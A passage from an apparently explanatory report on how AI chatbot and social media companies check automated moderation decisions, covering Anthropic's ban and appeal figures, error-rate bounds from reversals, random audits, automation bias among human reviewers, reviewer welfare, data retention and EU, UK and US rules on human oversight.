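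The cost rule shows how much an appeal is worth when the action is reversible. In the earlier example, a wrongful ban cost $500 and a miss cost $1,000, so the threshold for banning without a reviewer was 33.3%. Suppose a wrongful ban costs only $50 if the company reverses it promptly, 40% of wrongly banned users appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. Then 32% of wrongful bans cost $50 and the rest cost $500, for an average of $356. Ignoring the cost of handling appeals, the threshold falls only to about 26%. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, it would fall to about 5%.

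An appeal can largely replace a review beforehand if the action is reversible and nearly all innocent users appeal and win quickly. It's easy to tell whether a ban is reversible, but companies rarely publish enough data to show how many innocent users get their accounts back.

### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes more than most companies. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 of its 11.4 million bans. In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 bans. The table also includes two earlier periods, from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic's August 2025 update.

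| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

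Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, but reversals grew 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain the difference. Its bans may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have started banning different kinds of accounts.

Treating either 10.6% or 0.37% as the share of bans that were wrong requires an assumption about the 11 million accounts that didn't appeal. If they were as likely to be innocent as the ones that did, and the reviewers made no mistakes, then 10.6% of all bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million. If all of them deserved their bans, the figure is 0.37%.

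The true error rate could easily be between 0.37% and 10.6%. Innocent users have more reason to appeal than spammers, who can open another account, and that would make 10.6% too high. But 0.37% is probably too low, because some innocent users give up and reviewers reject some valid appeals.

About nine in ten appeals against Anthropic's bans failed, which would also happen if most of the bans were right. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, took the failures as proof that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand innocent people than let one guilty person go. It argues that most people who appeal are heavy users and developers who depend on Claude, but it offers no data for this, and guilty users lose little by appealing. If half of the appeals had succeeded, critics could have called that proof that half the bans were wrong.

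Even the 10.6% may be too low, because Anthropic counts all the appeals it received, including any it hadn't yet decided. If a quarter were still undecided at the end of June, about 14% of the decided appeals succeeded.

The largest unknown is how many of the banned accounts belonged to real people. Suppose 10 million of the accounts were fakes created in bulk, and nobody appealed those bans. All the appeals would then have come from the other 1.4 million, so about 28% of real users would have appealed and 3% would have got their accounts back. That 3% is eight times the 0.37% in the table, though both are based on the same published numbers.

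Other sources give only indirect evidence of who the banned users were. Anthropic bans accounts from unsupported locations, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from places such as China kept gaining access through subsidiaries elsewhere. A ban on those grounds can be correct even if nobody asked Claude for anything harmful. But many violators are paying customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke the company's rules supplied an estimated 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

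OpenAI is harder to assess. Its main transparency page gives no count of bans or appeals. Its EU filing covers complaints, but OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the filing counts warnings as suspensions, so those suspensions are not directly comparable with Anthropic's bans.

### A minimum number of mistakes

Appeals can't establish the error rate, but they can rule out some claims about it. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, start from the fact that every successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself has conceded was wrong. The number of wrongful removals is therefore at least the number of reversals. Some reversals may be mistakes or favours, so they allow for a share ε that weren't genuine:

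wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals.

In their example, a platform removes one million posts and has promised that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, which they call its *error budget*. If the platform then reverses 47,000 removals, it has conceded that 4.7% were wrong and that it missed its target. The budget allows 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform could have met the target only if at least 17,000 of the 47,000 reversed removals (36.2%) were in fact correct.

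Appeals data can give a valid minimum for the number of mistakes, but not a reliable estimate, because the people who appeal aren't typical. If fewer people appeal, the minimum is lower but still valid. The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal. If all the reversals are genuine, it exceeds the 3% budget once about 64% of the 47,000 reversals have come in. A worse platform, heading for 150,000 reversals, would exceed it after 20%.

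The argument rests on several assumptions:

- Each reversal belongs to one of the million removals and counts only once. Reversals of older removals don't count.
- The second reviewer used the same evidence, rules and standard of proof as the original decision.
- The second reviewer judged correctly, apart from the share that ε allows for.
- The platform set its target beforehand, for this particular group of removals, and didn't derive it from appeals.

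"Wrong" here means wrong under the platform's own rules, however bad those rules are.

The same-evidence requirement could matter a lot for Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that the company had begun asking some users with suspicious activity to verify their identity. If a banned user gets an account back by proving who they are, the original ban may still have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

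Agarwal and colleagues report no data, so it isn't known how often real records meet these conditions, but Anthropic's figures show how the check would work. If the company had promised that at most 0.3% of bans would be wrong, the 42,000 reversals would contradict that promise unless about 19% or more of them weren't genuine. They wouldn't contradict a promise of 1%. Only 3.5% of the banned accounts appealed, so even if Anthropic had granted every appeal, the reversals wouldn't have contradicted a promise of 5%. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to label a result like that "uninformative" instead of treating it as a pass.

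A company could also pass the check by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes. The check gives less protection to groups that appeal less. Even a very unfair ban adds nothing to the minimum if the user can't write a persuasive appeal in English.

The same reasoning gives a maximum for recall. If a platform correctly removes at most a million harmful posts and users' reports reveal another 140,000 it had missed, its recall can't be above about 88%. This method is much less useful for a chatbot, which gets few such reports.

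### What social media platforms report

The best public data on automated decisions comes from social media. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms describe their moderation twice, by filing a record of each action in a public database and by publishing totals in regular reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for eight platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period with a common template. The database held 630 million records from these platforms. The reports include each platform's own assessment of its automated systems, for example:

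| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook can report almost perfect accuracy while missing nearly half of the violations, because most posts are harmless. Suppose 100 posts in 10 million break a rule, and a system removes 52 of them along with 2 harmless ones. It has made 50 mistakes in 10 million decisions, so its accuracy rounds to 100%. A system that removed nothing would score almost as well. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for rare harms, and a company that publishes only accuracy discloses very little about how well its moderation works.

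If YouTube's recall figure is taken literally, its systems miss more than 99.8% of the user content that breaks its rules. It seems more likely that YouTube measured something different from the others. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found the same problem in earlier reports, where Instagram gave an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4% and TikTok an "error rate" of 1.4%. Instagram's rate depends on who appeals, so these figures don't show that TikTok's system was better.

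The two reporting channels also contradict each other on how much moderation is automatic. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its database records as involving no automation, even though it acted on practically all of that content on the day it appeared. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, concluded from 439 million earlier records that platforms enforce the vast majority of decisions automatically. That is probably right, but the exact share depends on which channel is used.

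Even the number of actions is uncertain. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database has only about 170,000. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations in one period, while the database had 12.6 million. In the next period, the database had the larger number. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell whether the platforms' reports or the database is right, or whether the platforms made errors or just counted differently.

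This makes it hard for outsiders to apply the check from Meta's researchers. TikTok's stated precision implies that about 2.4% of its automatic removals were wrong. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the same reports, Maynard finds that TikTok received 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million. That is about 2.8% of the 259 million own-initiative actions in TikTok's report, and 4.2% of the 169 million in the database. On either count, TikTok appears to have reversed more decisions than it admits getting wrong. But some complaints may concern decisions that people made, or removals from earlier months. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely explanation for this kind of contradiction.

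Comparing platforms also shows that an overturn rate is a poor guide to accuracy. YouTube's stated precision is the lowest of the eight, yet it reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints, while TikTok claims much higher precision and reversed almost half. YouTube also suspended about 1.5 million users for manifestly unfounded complaints. These suspensions may deter frivolous complaints, but they could also deter people with a good case.

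The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, or nearly 50 million. Appeals therefore helped many people. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate" in the EU's data, but it covers only the decisions that users contested, so it doesn't show that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong.

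A few users take their case to an independent dispute body. By Maynard's count, there was about one such case for every 3,000 internal complaints with a reported outcome in late 2025, and 85.5% of the decided cases went against the platform. These cases were unusual because the users cared enough to keep going, but they still suggest that companies often don't take a fresh enough look when they review their own decisions.

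Banned users have the hardest time getting an outside review. Appeals Centre, one of the bodies that offer such reviews, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms don't supply the content it needs for a review in the vast majority of account suspension cases. If a body finds for the user whenever evidence is missing, some rulings against platforms show only that the platforms didn't cooperate. The centre's decisions aren't binding, Courthouse News reported, although the law requires platforms to engage in good faith.

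### Checking the cases nobody appealed

A *random audit* covers the users who never appeal. The company picks bans at random and has people decide those cases again. It should mix in some accounts that it didn't ban, so that the reviewers can't guess the original decision.

Auditing a random sample of bans takes little work. Suppose Anthropic audited 1,000 of its 11.4 million bans and found that 20 were wrong. The estimated error rate would be about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%, or between 140,000 and 350,000 wrongful bans. At half an hour per case, the audit would take 500 hours, while reviewing all the appeals at five minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. The audit would also give a much narrower range for the number of wrongful bans than the appeals do.

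A simple random sample can still include too few real users. If 10 million of the bans hit fake accounts, only about 120 of the 1,000 audited bans would involve real users. The company should therefore sample long-standing accounts separately from those it banned within minutes of their creation, and also sample separately by language and reason for the ban.

Audits can also find missed harms, but purely random checks are slow when harm is rare. In the earlier example, with 10 million exchanges and five misses a day, 10,000 daily checks would find one miss about every 200 days. Suppose that four of the five misses are among the 20,000 exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Checking 1,000 of those a day would find one miss about every five days, with a tenth as many checks. Each miss found would represent about 20 in that group. The fifth miss, which the classifier scored as perfectly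 safe, would remain almost impossible to find.

Auditors usually follow the same rulebook as the system they are checking, and often have the same training as appeal reviewers. If the rulebook classifies all toxicology as dangerous, auditors will count the student's ban as correct, and an appeal will fail for the same reason. Outside experts could catch this kind of mistake if the company lets them question the rules as well as individual decisions.

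Comparing an audit with appeals can expose faulty records, but it is poor at detecting worsening moderation. Suppose an audit concludes that at most 10,000 of a million removals were wrong, yet the platform has already reversed 47,000. The audit or the count of reversals is almost certainly wrong. If moderation gets worse, however, and the audit measures it correctly, the audit's maximum rises too, and the two figures remain consistent. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the number of reversals is a valid minimum for the number of wrongful removals, the figures contradict each other no more often than the audit's upper confidence limit falls below the true number, however bad the moderation is. To detect a decline, the platform has to compare the audit with a target set beforehand.

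Finding mistakes also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix the cause. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly chose 5–10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent the cases back.

An audit helps wrongly banned users outside the sample only if the company finds the cause of each mistake. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrongful bans in the sample came from one faulty rule. About 170,000 of the 11.4 million bans would then probably be wrong for the same reason, four times as many as Anthropic reversed on appeal. The company could look up every account that the rule had banned and restore those banned by mistake without waiting for appeals.

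## Do human reviewers make better decisions than the system?

Human reviewers often judge cases better than the system does, and escalation, appeals and audits all depend on this. But the advantage can disappear when reviewers are in a hurry or have already seen the system's verdict.

### Reviewers and models on the same cases

Most of the data comes from social media. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has specialists label a *golden set* of items, then tests its ordinary trained reviewers and several language models on it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report results for two policies. The table gives percentage-point differences from one ordinary reviewer:

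| Who decided | Policy A: F1 | Policy A: false positive rate | Policy B: F1 | Policy B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.4 | −1.9 | +2.7 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three models | −1.8 | −2.7 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +3.3 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3.8 | −2.7 | −4.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

Three reviewers voting together beat a single reviewer on every measure. Gemini had a slightly higher F1 score than a single reviewer but flagged more harmless items. Pinterest keeps the actual scores confidential, so the table doesn't show whether its reviewers are right 70% or 95% of the time. All three models now have successors.

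F1 scores can make a model seem closer to a human reviewer than it is. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test on adult content in which Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.5 points of a reviewer's F1 but had a false positive rate 47.7 points higher. The test set had similar numbers of violating and acceptable items. A model with that error rate would be useless on real traffic, where nearly everything is acceptable.

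Professional reviewers did better than AI models in a test by Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.98 for the reviewers and 0.91 for the best models. Reviewing the 1,500 videos cost $974 with people and $28 with one of those models. However, the answer key consisted of the reviewers' own labels, with corrections by a senior colleague who checked only a sample. Any reviewer's mistake that the colleague missed counted against models that got the video right.

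### When people disagree

Reasonable people also disagree about some cases, which an answer key doesn't show. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared decisions about rudeness on the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's moderators and two of the researchers agreed with each other on 83–92% of posts, depending on the pair. Seven language models agreed with the moderators on 84–91%. By this measure, the models agreed with the moderators about as often as another person would. But a content filter produced some of this agreement, because Microsoft's service refused to pass 136 of the posts to GPT-5, and the researchers counted each refusal as a verdict of "rude".

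Raw agreement can mislead when harm is rare. If two reviewers each flag 5% of items at random, they will agree about 90% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Several recent tests found low kappas for models on cases that depend on context. In *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), models and human annotators judged slurs that members of the targeted group may use among themselves, and kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.25 for a small Claude model on 1.25 million news comments. The model caught 65% of the toxic comments and flagged 19% of the others, which implies that only about 22% of its flags were correct.

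*PROBE* (2026), the test closest to an AI service, checked whether AI agents had broken written policies. Two people agreed almost perfectly and found violations in 20% of cases, while a language model judge flagged 77%. The judge missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, about three for every correct flag. Human review would help a great deal there, although a better model or clearer instructions might help more cheaply.

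In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz (2026) found that larger models tended to do best on items where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized models where people disagreed. Tests that keep only the agreed answers can therefore overstate how well a model handles disputed cases, the ones a service is most likely to escalate.

A moderation system can also fail because its reviewers never see the harmful items. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, checked 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky's mixture of software and human moderators flagged no safe posts in this sample but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. Gemini 3.5 caught 67%, though 55% of its flags were right. The percentages are rough because there were so few unsafe posts. They are evidence that Bluesky's moderation has poor coverage rather than that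 its moderators judge posts badly.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. For example, a reviewer who sees "biological weapons: 0.93" above the student's question about the toxin has to decide whether to contradict the score as well as whether the question is dangerous. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept a machine's wrong answer, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the machine missed. A moderator who confirms a wrongful ban makes an error of commission, while one who misses a violation because they skimmed an unflagged account makes an error of omission.

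Reviewers seem to accept the system's decisions mainly because checking them takes more effort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this bias, which varies in size with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables each of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that had supposedly come from an AI, and the workers had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Half of the workers also had to correct any figure they rejected.

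The extra work led those workers to accept more wrong figures but also to reject fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A moderation company that asks for a written reason only when a reviewer overrules the system should likewise expect reviewers to confirm more flags.

The kind of error mattered more. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the task's rules to spot. Most moderation mistakes are of this last kind. Few reviewers will fail to notice that a cake recipe was wrongly flagged, but many may struggle to decide whether a rule on dangerous biology covers toxin storage.

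Professionals may do better than online workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the bias was much weaker in other studies that did the same. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers who had no stake in the result.

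Expertise only partly protects people from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. In a 2023 experiment led by the radiologist Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Content moderators do faster, more repetitive work than radiologists, so they could easily be more prone to this bias.

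People can make worse decisions when the system assisting them is more accurate. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. Some people instead distrust software even when it outperforms them, especially after seeing it fail.

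### When a person and a machine do worse than one of them

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes one example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%.

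Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for experiments with generative AI, and found the same pattern in 420 mostly new papers. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary:

| A person with AI, compared with | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

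The new result matters because it shows the loss again, this time with newer tools. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss had disappeared when the 2024 analysis was restricted to its latest studies, from 2022 and 2023. Until the new result, the loss might have been a problem only with older tools.

The evidence has limits. Only 171 of the 1,955 new results include a test of the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because the researchers pick the winner after seeing the scores, while a company has to choose beforehand. The results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a weak guide to how any particular moderation team would perform.

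Much of the variation depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, people and AI working together showed a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI outperformed people.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a reviewer reverses 70% of the system's wrong flags but also 10% of its correct ones:

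| Share of flags that are correct | Without review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 27% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 95% | 89% |

Human review improves decisions when fewer than 87.5% of flags are correct. The share is usually far lower for rare harms, even after a good cascade, so the meta-analysis is less discouraging for human review in moderation than it first appears. It gives more reason for caution about reviewing matches with known illegal images, where the software is nearly always right. These percentages count both kinds of mistake equally, whereas the earlier rule for a fallible reviewer weights them by the harm they do.

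Dividing the work between a person and the system may be better than having a person check everything. In the 2026 data, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this link may not be causal. In moderation, the software could find the relevant messages in a long conversation, and a person could judge what the user meant.

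### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

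Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

Commenting on Google's Gmail bans, Green pointed out that reviewers have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

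One objection is that the first step is too general. People do improve on machines at tasks they do better, and the bias seems weaker among experts doing their own work. Green can accept this, since his proposal allows human oversight wherever an agency has evidence that it works. His criticism then applies only to untested oversight, which is common.

Another argument for human review is that reviewers do more than correct errors. A banned user can give a reviewer information that no classifier would have requested. This is a good reason to have reviewers, but only if they are allowed to hear from the user. The Google moderators who presumably looked at the father's medical photographs never asked him about them.

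Green's argument also fits some remediations better than others. A government can decide not to use an algorithm to set prison sentences, but a chatbot company can hardly check millions of replies without software. If the company concluded that its reviewers were useless, it might dismiss them and keep the classifier. Green's demand for evidence before a system is used is most reasonable for bans and police reports, where a delay is often possible and a mistake is serious.

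Blame doesn't always fall on the reviewer. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the families are suing OpenAI, not the employees who read the messages. But a company could still cite a review as evidence that it had been careful, even if the review was poor.

### Conditions that change the result

More time helps reviewers only a little. In the emissions experiment, workers who spent longer were somewhat more accurate after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences, but the raw correlation was close to zero. Reviewers who lack the information they need can't make up for it by taking longer.

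Context can improve human reviewers' decisions. Krass (2025) interviewed the economist Alex Moehring about experiments in which combining people with AI often produced no measurable gain. In a radiology experiment by Moehring and colleagues, AI predictions didn't improve doctors' readings on average, but the patient's clinical history did. For a moderator, the equivalent of that history is the whole conversation, the account's record and any explanation from the user.

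Models benefit from context too, so a comparison that gives it only to people can exaggerate the value of human review. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of Bluesky posts that models flagged and raised the models' F1 by up to 25%. When Pinterest gave GPT-5.4 its complete policy, the share of violations the model caught went from 8 percentage points below a reviewer's to 2 points above, but its false positives also rose. A company should give a model the same context as its reviewers before concluding that only a person can handle a type of case.

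It also matters whether reviewers see the system's score before they decide, because a reviewer who hasn't seen it can't simply agree with it. In a fact-checking experiment by Moehring and colleagues, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Letting the AI decide the confident cases and people decide the rest captured most of the benefit, and showing those people the prediction added very little. Fully blind review is impractical for a 40-page conversation, since the reviewer needs to know where to look. A reasonable compromise is to highlight the passage but hide the score and the recommended action until the reviewer has answered.

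Workload affects accuracy partly through boredom. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If moderators behave similarly, they will miss real threats in a queue where 98% of flags are false, which would support Axelsson's untested guess about ignored alarms. Removing false flags with a second classifier may therefore help keep reviewers alert.

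Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system. Better training wouldn't have helped the OpenAI staff who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge account, because management made the decision. Even where the reviewer has the final say, overruling the system should take no more clicks, explanations or approvals than confirming its decision.

The effect of feedback on reviewers is harder to assess. Workers who saw three wrong figures at the start of the emissions task were no more careful afterwards. But they had to notice those errors themselves, and telling reviewers about their mistakes might work better. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no effect either, though it was only £0.75. Attitudes towards AI made more difference, and sceptical people caught more of its errors. Tian and colleagues observe that a company can change a model's instructions in seconds, whereas retraining a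 global workforce is slow and expensive. The same feedback may therefore improve the software faster than it improves the reviewers.

### What review costs the people involved

The material moderators review can seriously harm them. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In a separate case in Kenya, medical reports submitted in 2024 diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. People who join a lawsuit aren't a random sample, so these diagnoses don't show how common the condition is among moderators.

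AI services have a similar problem, even though much of their content is text. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of abuse and violence, which OpenAI used to build a safety filter. Automation moves some of the exposure from daily review to the labelling of training data. It can still reduce the total, since one labelled example can help a classifier judge millions of later ones. At Pinterest, a model does most of the labelling for measurement, and trained staff with wellness support check a sample. Having three people vote on every case raises F1 by about three points but triples the number of people who see each disturbing image.

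Review also intrudes on users' privacy, and most of those affected have done nothing wrong (about 98% under the single classifier in the earlier example, and 73% under the cascade). Some of these people will have told the chatbot about an illness, an affair or a crime committed against them.

A company can review a conversation later only if it keeps a copy. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability, including traffic from business customers and traffic that comes through other companies' platforms. It says it does this because some attacks are spread over many requests and because the stored data helps it identify and reduce false positives. It promises not to train models on the data or use it for anything except safety, to log all human access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

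These limits are sensible. Deletion protects everyone, because a thief or a court can't obtain a conversation that no longer exists, but the log protects users only if someone checks it and punishes employees who looked without a good reason. Even with both limits, the company stores everything in order to examine very little. At 10 million exchanges a day, 30 days of traffic is 300 million exchanges, about 3,000 of them harmful on the earlier assumptions.

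The time limit can also interfere with appeals. If a user appeals a ban after six weeks and the company has deleted the conversation, the second reviewer can't judge it afresh. Keeping flagged conversations until the appeal deadline would solve this, and the company could still delete the rest on schedule.

### How to tell whether a review is real

The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant cases with known answers among their ordinary ones. The planted cases should look like normal work and include both wrongful and correct flags, because a reviewer who confirms every flag will get all the correct ones right. The wrongful flags should require judgement about the rules, such as a flag on a nurse's question about lethal doses, since people catch obvious slips fairly easily. Small samples give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who spots 35 of 50 planted errors has a measured catch rate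 of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%.

The rate at which reviewers overrule the system is easier to collect but harder to interpret. In the cascade example, 27% of flags are correct, so the reviewer described earlier should overrule about 54% of all flags. A team that overruled 5% would be confirming at least 68 wrong flags for every 100 flags reviewed. For hash matches, 5% might be suspiciously high. The company therefore has to compare the rate with an independent estimate of the system's precision. Even a plausible rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, because someone who tossed a coin would overrule 50%. Beck and colleagues suggest monitoring for individuals who accept or reject every suggestion.

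A company can measure automation bias by showing different reviewers the same planted case with different scores attached. If 90% confirm the flag when the score is 0.95 and only 50% do when it is 0.55, the score is changing many of their decisions. Hiding the score from a random group of reviewers would show whether they make better decisions without it.

Decision times can show that reviewers didn't have time to read a whole conversation. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word conversation takes 20 minutes to read. If reviewers typically decide such cases in 90 seconds, they are judging excerpts, and the company shouldn't tell a banned user that a person reviewed the whole conversation.

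Sending some cases to two reviewers independently helps find the cause of mistakes. Pinterest checks for unclear rules or poor training when kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, is low. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding, and adding more reviewers with the same training won't fix it. A company should also track what happens after a reviewer overrules the system, including how often a manager reverses the decision and how long the user waits for the account to reopen.

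Finally, the company can test the system alone, reviewers alone and the two together on the same cases. If the two together do no better than the system alone, the company can give reviewers information that the system lacks, or have them check unflagged exchanges for harms the system missed.

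## What human oversight does the law require?

The law requires human involvement in few moderation decisions. None of the main laws in the EU, the UK or the US requires a chatbot company to have a person check a blocked answer or a fallback. Banned users have more protection, most of it from data protection law. The rules on reporting to the authorities cover when a company must report, but generally not who decides.

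Some entries in this table are uncertain because courts have had little chance to apply the rules to chatbots:

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do | Blocked answer or fallback | Ban | Report to the authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | A hosting service restricts a user because of their content | Nothing, but the company must give reasons | Probably not covered | Covered if the chatbot counts as hosting | Not covered |
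| Same Act, Article 18 | A hosting service learns of a suspected crime that threatens life or safety | Nothing specified | Not covered | Not covered | Required |
| Same Act, Article 20 | A user of an online platform complains | Supervise the decision on the complaint | Not covered | Covered only for platform features | Not covered |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision has a serious effect | Reconsider it, with power to change it | Very rarely covered | Often covered | Possibly covered |
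| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A company supplies a high-risk AI system | Be able to understand, override and stop it | Not covered | Rarely covered | Rarely covered |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | As for the EU GDPR | Reconsider the decision on request | Very rarely covered | Often covered | Possibly covered |
| US federal law on child abuse material | A provider learns of apparent material | Nothing | Not covered | Not covered | Required |

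### Which parts of a chatbot the Digital Services Act covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates *intermediary services*, which are companies that carry, store or help people find other people's information. All of them have some duties. *Hosting services*, which store information at a user's request, have more duties, and *online platforms*, which also spread that information to the public, have more still. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force, and a correction published in March 2026 doesn't affect the English version.

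In the text that the Council of the EU published, content moderation means acting on information "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so blocking it doesn't fit the definition. The prompt does come from the user, so the rules on moderation might apply if a classifier stops the student's toxin question before the model replies. They probably don't apply if it stops the same exchange halfway through the answer. Probably nobody intended this distinction, since the EU finished the Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

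Suspending part of the service can trigger some of the rules. The argument that a fallback does this looks weak, because the user still gets an answer.

Anthropic treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Digital Services Act (DSA). For those aspects, its February 2026 overview for the EU describes two kinds of enforcement. Anthropic and its outside search provider act against web addresses with illegal content, and Anthropic acts against accounts that break the rules. The company presents Claude's training and prompt classifiers as protections that also apply to the parts of the service outside the DSA. On that reading, a user has no claim under the DSA when Claude refuses an ordinary question.

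### Reasons, complaints and error rates

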